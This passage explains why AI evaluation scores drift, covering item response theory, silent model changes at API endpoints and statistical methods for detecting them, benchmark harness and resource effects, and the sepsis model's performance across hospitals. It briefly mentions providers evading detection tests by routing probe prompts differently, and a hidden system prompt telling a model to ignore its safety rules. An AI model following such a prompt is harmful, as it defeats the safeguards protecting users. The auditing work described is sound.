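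The assumption held fairly well for ImageNetV2, where every classifier lost a similar number of points. It can fail if model A saw the old test items in training. Part of A's drop then comes from losing memorised answers, which makes the estimate of B's score on the old test too high. The assumption fails badly for the MT-Bench judges. If a tester replaces Qwen with Claude as the judge and uses Gemini 3 Flash as the reference, Gemini's score rises by 0.66, so the score for Qwen's unchanged answers should rise from 8.02 to 8.68. It actually falls to 5.99, and the tester would wrongly conclude that Qwen had become 2.69 points worse. Using several reference models would reveal the problem, because their scores would change by different amounts.

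### Finding items that behave differently

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, can test the assumption item by item. Its simplest form is the equation behind NIST's mixed model, in which the log-odds of a right answer equal the system's ability a minus the item's difficulty d. If two models answer the same item, d cancels when we subtract one model's log-odds from the other's, so the difference should be the same for easy and hard items. Here are made-up results for two versions of the assistant.

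| Messages about | Version A right | Version B right | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 73% | 88% | 1.0 |
| Billing | 50% | 73% | 1.0 |
| Technical faults | 27% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Returns | 50% | 40% | −0.4 |

Version B is better by the same amount on three types of message, although its lead in percentage points varies from 15 to 23. The returns messages do not fit this pattern. Perhaps the retailer shortened its returns period and version B learned the new rule, but the reference answers still have the old one. Psychologists use the term differential item functioning when a test item behaves differently for different groups of test-takers, and item drift when its difficulty changes over time. The method shows which messages testers should inspect, but not what is wrong with them.

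It also needs a lot of data. With 50 returns messages, the standard error of the last figure in the table is about 0.4, and the gap of 1.4 between −0.4 and 1.0 is 3.5 times the standard error. With ten messages, the standard error is about 0.9, and the gap could easily be due to chance. If testers check 500 individual messages at the 5% significance level, they should expect about 25 false alarms.

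A change that affects every item equally is harder to detect. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities the same, so testers cannot tell from the results alone whether the test got harder or the system got weaker. They have to choose some items, called anchors, that they have good reason to believe are unchanged. If a new grading program is stricter on every item, no item can serve as an anchor, and the assistant will seem to have got worse.

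Regrading stored answers avoids this difficulty, because the quality of a stored answer cannot change. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version of the theory designed for grades. The probability that a judge gives an answer a grade of k or higher is

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −α(θ − β_k) ) ).

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β_k is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of getting a grade of at least k, and α is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 and α is 2. If the judge's threshold for a grade of 4, β_4, rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the chance that the answer gets at least a 4 falls from 73% to 27%.

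Choi and colleagues made small changes to a judge's instructions, such as typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, and had it grade the same answers under each version. They estimated one θ for each answer and a separate α and set of thresholds for each version of the instructions, so that a change in the judge would not look like a change in the answers. The retailer could do the same with its old and new judges. But θ is estimated from the judges' grades, so if both judges are too generous to long replies, the method will treat long replies as better.

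## Changes in the model

The message assistant's vendor can change the model without changing its name. The retailer's software sends each message to an endpoint, an address on the vendor's servers assigned to a named model, and the vendor decides what runs there. Some vendors offer endpoints fixed to one dated version, but customers cannot directly check that the version stays the same.

The biggest change is a switch to a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many weights. The company announced this in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have seen the same model name as before.

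Vendors also fine-tune their models regularly, for example to stop them from answering harmful requests. To cut costs, a vendor can use quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. The vendor can also change how the model selects tokens, through common settings such as temperature and top-p. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 80%. New chips or serving software can change how the computer rounds its calculations.

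The same model can behave differently when different companies offer it. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitored several companies' endpoints for one model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the endpoint from Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes, while DeepInfra's seemed to change at almost every check.

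### Better on average, worse on some messages

Suppose the vendor updates the model, and the retailer runs its 500 test messages on both versions.

| Messages about | Number | Right before the update | Right after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical faults | 100 | 65 | 90 |
| Warranties | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| Everything else | 380 | 367 | 364 |
| All | 500 | 450 | 460 |

Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but accuracy on warranties falls from 90% to 30%. A case that goes from right to wrong is a negative flip, and one that goes from wrong to right is a positive flip. If each row of the table changed in only one direction, there were 15 negative flips and 25 positive ones, or 3% and 5% of the test. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two rates:

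new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

The average alone leaves the negative flip rate very uncertain. The new version got 40 messages wrong, so the rate could be anywhere from zero, if the old version got all 40 wrong too, to 8%, if the old version got them all right.

If two runs of an unchanged assistant disagree on 40 messages, as in the noise-floor example, about 20 of those are negative flips, so a total of 15 is not evidence of damage. The better evidence is that 12 of the 15 concern warranties, which make up only 4% of the test. Testers can also run individual messages five times on each version. If the old version is right every time and the new version is wrong every time, chance is an unlikely explanation, because an unchanged model would produce that pattern with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024.

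Negative flips can be common in language models. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On one mathematics task, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, but 77.2% of its answers changed. If each question has a single right answer, GPT-3.5 got at most 22.8% of the questions right both times, because only that share of its answers stayed the same. At least 30.6 − 22.8 = 7.8% of the questions therefore went from right to wrong, about a quarter of those it got right in March. The negative flip rate could have been as high as 29.8%. Some of these flips may be ordinary variation between runs.

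### Outdated expectations

People who work with a system learn where it tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. Suppose the retailer's staff know the assistant is weak on technical faults. They read all its replies on that subject and correct the wrong ones, but they let replies on other subjects go out unread.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's errors | 50 | 40 |
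| Errors that staff correct | 35 | 10 |
| Errors that reach customers | 15 | 30 |

The assistant makes fewer errors after the update, but twice as many reach customers. If staff learned to read the 20 warranty replies too, only 16 errors would reach customers.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that when people make decisions with a model's advice, an update can make the model more accurate but the person and model together less accurate. The paper measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. On three classification tasks, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. The paper proposed adding a penalty during training for errors that the old model did not make, which can lower overall accuracy.

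The assistant's compatibility score is 435/450, or 97%, but the number of errors reaching customers doubled because most of the new errors were in a subject that staff had stopped checking. A compatibility score is therefore more useful if testers calculate it separately for each type of message.

An automatic predictor built from the old version's results goes out of date in the same way. It will now overestimate the new version's performance on warranties and underestimate it on technical faults, so even an improvement makes its forecasts less accurate.

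Users of language models also learn which instructions work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, point out that finding good instructions for a particular use takes a lot of work, and an update can stop them from working even if the model could still do the task with different ones. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 added other text to the code it wrote, which could break software designed to receive only code. This evidence is less direct than a study of people's decisions, because Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the models and did not measure what users expected of them.

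### The dispute over ChatGPT

By July 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the first version of a paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou seemed to confirm it. The three researchers had asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored 0%, even though neither could recognise a prime. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. The models often listed the divisors they needed to check but did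 not do the divisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' default answer had changed, and that there was no evidence the models had lost an ability. They distinguish a model's capabilities, or what it can do with suitable instructions, from its behaviour, or how it responds to particular instructions. Capabilities come mainly from the expensive initial training, which vendors do not repeat for an existing model, while routine fine-tuning can change behaviour a lot. They also objected that the paper's code generation test checked whether GPT-4's output could run exactly as written, so a correct program with extra text around it counted as a failure.

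Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the paper and tested composite numbers as well as primes. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. They attribute this partly to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. They describe the problem with code as an increase in formatting mistakes.

The revision supports part of each side's case. If half the mixed set was prime, and accuracy on primes stayed as first reported, accuracy on composites must have risen from about 70% to almost 100%. The June figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, since the model was calling almost everything composite. The March figures fit it less well, because a model that called everything prime would have scored 50%, not 84%. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, so their list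 had no even numbers and none ending in 5. A model that could recognise only the easiest composites would do badly on their list but better on one that included those numbers.

GPT-4 therefore got worse at this task with these instructions, but it might have done better with others. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor still held that slightly different instructions would bring out the same capabilities. An operational envelope describes a system with particular instructions, so a change in behaviour is enough to change the envelope of the retailer's system. If the model still has the ability, rewording the instructions may be enough to fix the problem.

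The developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined and thought people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. But he objected to the lack of release notes and asked how developers could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways.

### Tracking log probabilities

Customers can test for an undocumented change themselves. They start from the hypothesis that an endpoint's outputs still follow the same probability distribution. They collect outputs from two periods, measure how much the two sets differ, and calculate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If the p-value is very small, they can reject the hypothesis.

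Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, apply this test to the probabilities from which the model picks its output. Some endpoints return log probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities, for the 5 to 20 most probable next tokens. The test has four steps:

1. In each period, send the single letter "x" several times and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities.
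2. Average each token's log probability over each period. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
3. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
4. Mix the responses from both periods, split them at random into two groups, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the original value.

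Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10% in one period and 40%, 40% and 10% in the next. The differences in log probability are 0.22, 0.29 and 0, so S is 0.17. If only four of 1,000 random splits give a value that large, the p-value is 0.004.

A one-letter prompt can be enough to detect a change in a model, because fine-tuning and quantisation usually change all of the model's weights, which affects its output even on unrelated prompts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested this method on 58 altered versions they made of each of five small models. It distinguished altered models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was much less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and makes far smaller changes to the weights.

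The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. This adds up to 42.8 years of monitoring, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. Testing each one at the 5% level would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next 24, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. Under this rule, they would not have reported the example above or many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory.

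They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, and a company that hosts them is not obliged to serve them unchanged. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but that does not fully explain why most of the suspected changes affected them. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three suspected changes in 11.3 years of combined monitoring, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years.

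No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers asked four of them about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Looking for near-ties

Many endpoints do not return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a test that needs only the output text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost equally likely to begin the output.

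At temperature 0, a small change in the weights does not change the output if the most probable token has a large lead. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding makes the output alternate between them, and a small change in the weights can give one of them a lasting lead.

The advantage of a near-tie grows as the temperature falls. For two tokens, the researchers' measure of how easy a change is to detect reduces to

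p(1 − p) × d² / T².

Here p is the probability of one of the two tokens, and T is the temperature. The model scores each token and then converts the scores to probabilities, and d is how much the update changes the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, p is 0.5, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises p(1 − p)/T² from 0.25 to 25. If one token's score is higher by 1, the same temperature change lowers p(1 − p)/T² from 0.20 to 0.005, because the model almost always picks that token at the lower temperature.

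To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The tester then sends five of these inputs 50 times each to get a reference sample. In each later check, the tester sends the same five inputs three times each and compares each token's share with its share in the reference sample.

Suppose the reference sample for one border input contains 25 responses beginning with "The" and 25 beginning with "A". After an update, all three new responses begin with "The". The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. This is weak evidence of a change, because three responses from an unchanged model would all agree a quarter of the time. But with five evenly balanced border inputs, an unchanged model would give three matching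 responses to every input only about once in 1,000 checks.

One study found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on the number of prompts tried and the budget for models that reason before answering. A separate study by the same researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this rule, and one of those changes matched Together AI's switch from Mistral to Ministral.

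That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. But the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the difference is not evidence that changes became more frequent.

### Comparing an endpoint with reference weights

Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they cannot detect a substitution that happened before monitoring began. If the model's weights are public, testers can run an authentic copy and compare the endpoint with it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this with 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations.

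They send each prompt once to the endpoint and 100 times to their own copy, then score every answer. To score an answer, they rank each of its tokens among the copy's possible next tokens, with the most probable ranked 1, and average the logarithms of these ranks. Answers made of less probable tokens get higher scores.

Next, they rank the endpoint's answer among the copy's 100 answers to the same prompt. If it scores higher than 90 of them, its rank is 0.9. When the endpoint runs the same model, its ranks over the 100 prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a model that prefers different tokens, too many ranks may fall near one end. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

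Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three models with 3 to 9 billion weights. A dishonest provider might send only some requests to a cheaper substitute, so they averaged the detection rate over every share from 0% to 100%. For 4-bit versions of the models, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64. For 8-bit versions it was 0.13 for one model and 0.05 for the other two, which is about what false alarms alone would produce. The test therefore could not reliably detect 8-bit quantisation, although a longer or more difficult task might have shown a difference.

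### Cost, access and false alarms

The next table compares the three methods. The costs are for hourly checks over a year, at the prices both Chauvin studies used for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | What testers need | Requests per check | Yearly cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities, which 23% of tested endpoints returned | 1 | $0.14 | Unknown in live use |
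| Border inputs | Text output and at least one near-tie | 15 | $2.20 | Unknown in live use |
| Rank-based test | Public weights and a computer to run them | 100 | About $315 for output tokens alone | 6% to 9% of trials |

The $315 covers 100 answers of 30 tokens every hour, but not the prompts or the 10,000 answers that the testers' own copy has to generate for each set of prompts. Few customers would run this test every hour, but it could be affordable as an occasional check.

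The cheaper methods also compare well with repeating a benchmark. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues estimate that asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year. The benchmark achieved an AUROC of 0.878 on their altered models, slightly below the 0.915 for log probabilities. In the later study, border inputs achieved an AUROC of about 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while the best text-only alternative reached 0.61.

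The false-alarm rates for the rank-based test come from running the same model on a different type of chip, at a 5% significance level. The true rates for the live monitoring studies are unknown because providers confirmed so few changes. Both monitoring studies reduced false alarms by ignoring small or brief changes, so they probably missed some real changes.

A provider could also evade some of these tests by recognising a one-letter prompt and sending it to the original model, while sending customers' messages to a cheaper one. The rank-based test is harder to evade because its prompts look like normal traffic. Providers can also make testing more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

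### What can cause an alarm

All these tests detect changes in output, which can have causes other than a change in the model. When Zhu and colleagues left the weights unchanged but added a hidden system prompt that encouraged a model to ignore its safety rules, their average detection rate was between 0.86 and 0.90, much higher than for quantisation. A system prompt belongs to the environment, so the retailer could wrongly blame the model for an alarm from this test.

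Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a test of whether a relay, a company that resells access to other companies' models, serves the model it claims to. They ask the relay to choose from short lists of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, and compare its choices with those from a trusted endpoint. Each audit takes 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

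The researchers kept each of those four models the same but changed its instructions or settings. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, caused alarms in at most 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Moderate changes, such as a request for answers in a particular format, caused alarms in 99% to 100% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. Large changes, such as an instruction to prefer the last option, caused alarms in every audit of GPT-6 Sol.

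Even trivial differences can trigger some tests. In one of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, an older test that compares answers character by character raised an alarm every time because the endpoint left out a space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the alarm rate to 21%. Hardware changes can also be detected. After Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers because a machine had failed.

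Testers can sometimes identify a substitute model. In simulations, Miao and colleagues picked the right one from 15 candidates 98% of the time, using five responses to each of five questions. But the method works only if the true substitute is among the candidates, and in the simulations the relay had changed nothing else.

None of these tests measures quality. Together AI's customers may have received better answers after the switch to a larger model, but worse answers would have triggered the same alarm. Quality can also fall without an alarm. A test of the first token will usually miss a change that only makes answers shorter, and a few requests may miss an intermittent fault, such as the serving faults that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Small changes may also take time to detect. When Leshin and colleagues lowered a model's temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, their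 system needed 18 hourly checks of 800 requests each to detect the change. After an alarm, the retailer still has to rerun its own test messages to find out whether the assistant got worse, and on which subjects.

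## Changes in the environment

The message assistant can get worse even when its model, training data and test messages stay the same. The cause may then be a change in the software and computers around the model, in its users or in the wider world.

### Memory, processors and time limits

An agent that writes software installs programs, runs tests and edits files on a computer, so it can fail because the computer runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark.

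Anthropic's engineers noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in their computing cluster. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed that amount but shut a task down as soon as it went over, while the service behind the official leaderboard let tasks go over briefly.

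The engineers then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows three of the settings.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the noise (p = 0.40) |
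| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra memory, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevents crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

Above that level, extra memory makes the test easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain must have come from attempts that previously failed without crashing. With no limit, agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which works when memory is plentiful but crashes under a tight limit before the agent has written any code. Others write the mathematics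 from scratch and need much less memory. The limit therefore affects both the scores and which models do well.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks set a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount meets this condition. But the score difference has a p-value of 0.40, which is weak evidence that the true difference is zero, so the higher ceiling may still make the test slightly easier.

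The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that the success rate was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. If its agent varied as much between runs as the median agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard error of this difference would be about 1 point. Chance could explain the difference, although the score rose at every increase in memory.

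The same pattern appeared with several Anthropic models, but its size varied, and Anthropic has not tested other companies' models rigorously. Its engineers also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when its servers are busy, but they did not measure the effect. They advise doubting any leaderboard lead of less than 3 points unless both systems ran under the same documented conditions.

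The retailer could have a similar problem if it tested the assistant on a lightly used server that waited up to a minute for each order record. If the live server times out after five seconds, the assistant will have to answer some customers without the record.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors occur because a model refuses a task or exceeds its maximum output length.

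Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. A setting that allows up to 128,000 tokens of output might have helped, but the maintainers had not turned it on. A limit that does not affect one model can therefore lower another's score.

The maintainers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others. A model's scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 can differ because of the new resources, which are part of the environment, or because of the new tasks, which are test data. The version number now shows what testers must do after each update. The first digit changes when they must run the agents again, the second when they need only regrade stored results, and the third when they can keep the old results.

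### One model under two harnesses

A harness can affect scores even more than memory does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which an agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with human players. On 3 September 2026, the organisation that runs the test published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

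The first score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by summarising them, which is called compaction. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

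| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores used different levels of reasoning effort. The gap between the harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. Raising the effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, so an estimate of how much reasoning helps this model applies only to the harness used to measure it.

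OpenAI had already looked into the cause with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives scores only for both changes together, so the effect of each one can't be separated.

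OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products, because these match real use. OpenAI also benefits from the higher scores. ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and now publishes both results. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

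The relevant harness for an operational envelope is the one the customer will use. If the retailer's own software discards the assistant's earlier reasoning, a score from a harness that keeps it will probably be too high. Later updates to that software can also change the assistant's performance, as product changes did with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in 2026.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement was 55 points rather than 92.

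### A sepsis alert in different hospitals

Some of the best-documented changes among users and in the wider world come from hospitals. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. The software company Epic Systems supplies hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold.

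*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the original version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

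The change of hospital explains only part of the difference between the two AUROC figures. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and treated it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Both the hospital and the reference answers therefore changed, and the AUROC figures alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

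*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites studies at other hospitals in which the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

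### The pandemic and the sepsis alert

The environment can also change within one hospital. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts because the model was raising too many false ones. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) attributes the false alerts to the COVID-19 pandemic, which brought in different patients and changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

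The type of shift depends on which inputs the system records. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients with a fever have bacterial sepsis. The pandemic then adds 100 patients whose fever comes from COVID-19, and only four of them have bacterial sepsis. The chance that a patient with a fever has sepsis falls from 30% to 34/200, or 17%. For a model that sees only the fever, this is concept shift, because the same input now has a different probability of sepsis. If the model also received the result of a COVID-19 test, it could give each group its own probability. This would be covariate shift, because those two probabilities would stay the same while the mix of patients changed.

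Alerts also rose at hospitals outside Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that daily alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals while the number of patients fell by 35%, which is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient (1.43/0.65). But hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the extra alerts were probably correct. The alert counts show how much extra work staff had, but they don't separate false alerts from correct ones.

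Most changes are less dramatic than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues give several examples. A routine update to a hospital's record system can change the definition of a variable. New payment rules can lead doctors to record sepsis more often. After news of a celebrity's illness, people with few or no symptoms may ask for tests.

### New evidence from four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after those systems began using the new version. To compare the systems, the researchers found, for each one, the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

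| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site, and these AUROC figures are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Even so, a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold. Michigan needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of cases, so its staff would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

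The researchers suggest several reasons for the differences. The model seems to be better at predicting sepsis that begins before a patient arrives than sepsis that develops in hospital, and hospital-onset cases were more common at Michigan and Oregon. Those two sites also treat more complicated cases. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

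Each of the four sites had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the spread in the table reflects differences in the training data and the model as well as the environment.

A change in the frequency of sepsis can make alerts less useful even if the model recognises sepsis as well as before. At its threshold, the Oregon model catches 60% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 12% of the others. Suppose the share of patients with sepsis fell from 6.4% to MetroHealth's 1.8%, but typical patients with and without sepsis stayed the same. This is label shift, and the share of flagged patients who really had sepsis would be

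0.60 × 0.018 / (0.60 × 0.018 + 0.12 × 0.982) = 0.08.

Only 8% of flagged patients would have sepsis, compared with 26% before.

### Subgroups hidden by average accuracy

Hospitals often have to choose between models before they can test them on their own patients, and a common approach is to pick the one that is most accurate on the data developers already have. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that models that do better in the original setting can do worse on a large share of the cases in a new one, even though many studies have found that such models also do better in the new setting on average.

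Suppose model A is more accurate than model B at the first hospital. Both then read X-rays from 100 patients at a second hospital.

| Patients at the second hospital | Number | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 77 | 55 | 58 |
| Second group | 23 | 21 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 76 | 72 |

Model A has the better average, but B is better for 77 of the 100 patients as a group.

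One possible cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps in the original data but can fail elsewhere, such as the surgeons' ink marks around skin lesions.

The researchers' method, OODSelect, searches for such groups in four steps:

1. Train many different models on data from the original setting and measure each one's accuracy there.
2. Run every model on the data from the new setting and record which cases it gets right.
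3. Search for a subset of the new cases, of a chosen size, on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy in the original setting.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The team trained 1,800 models to detect any abnormality in chest X-rays. The training images came from four collections and the new images from a fifth. Over all 71,433 new images, the correlation between a model's accuracy on the original four collections and its accuracy on the new images was 0.86. But OODSelect found 55,000 of the new images, or 77%, for which the correlation was −0.60. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions affecting the lining of the lungs or the central part of the chest.

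The size of these groups varied between datasets. In a set of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, about half the new data had a clearly negative correlation, compared with about a quarter for wildlife photographs from a new camera location and 6% for a set of sketches.

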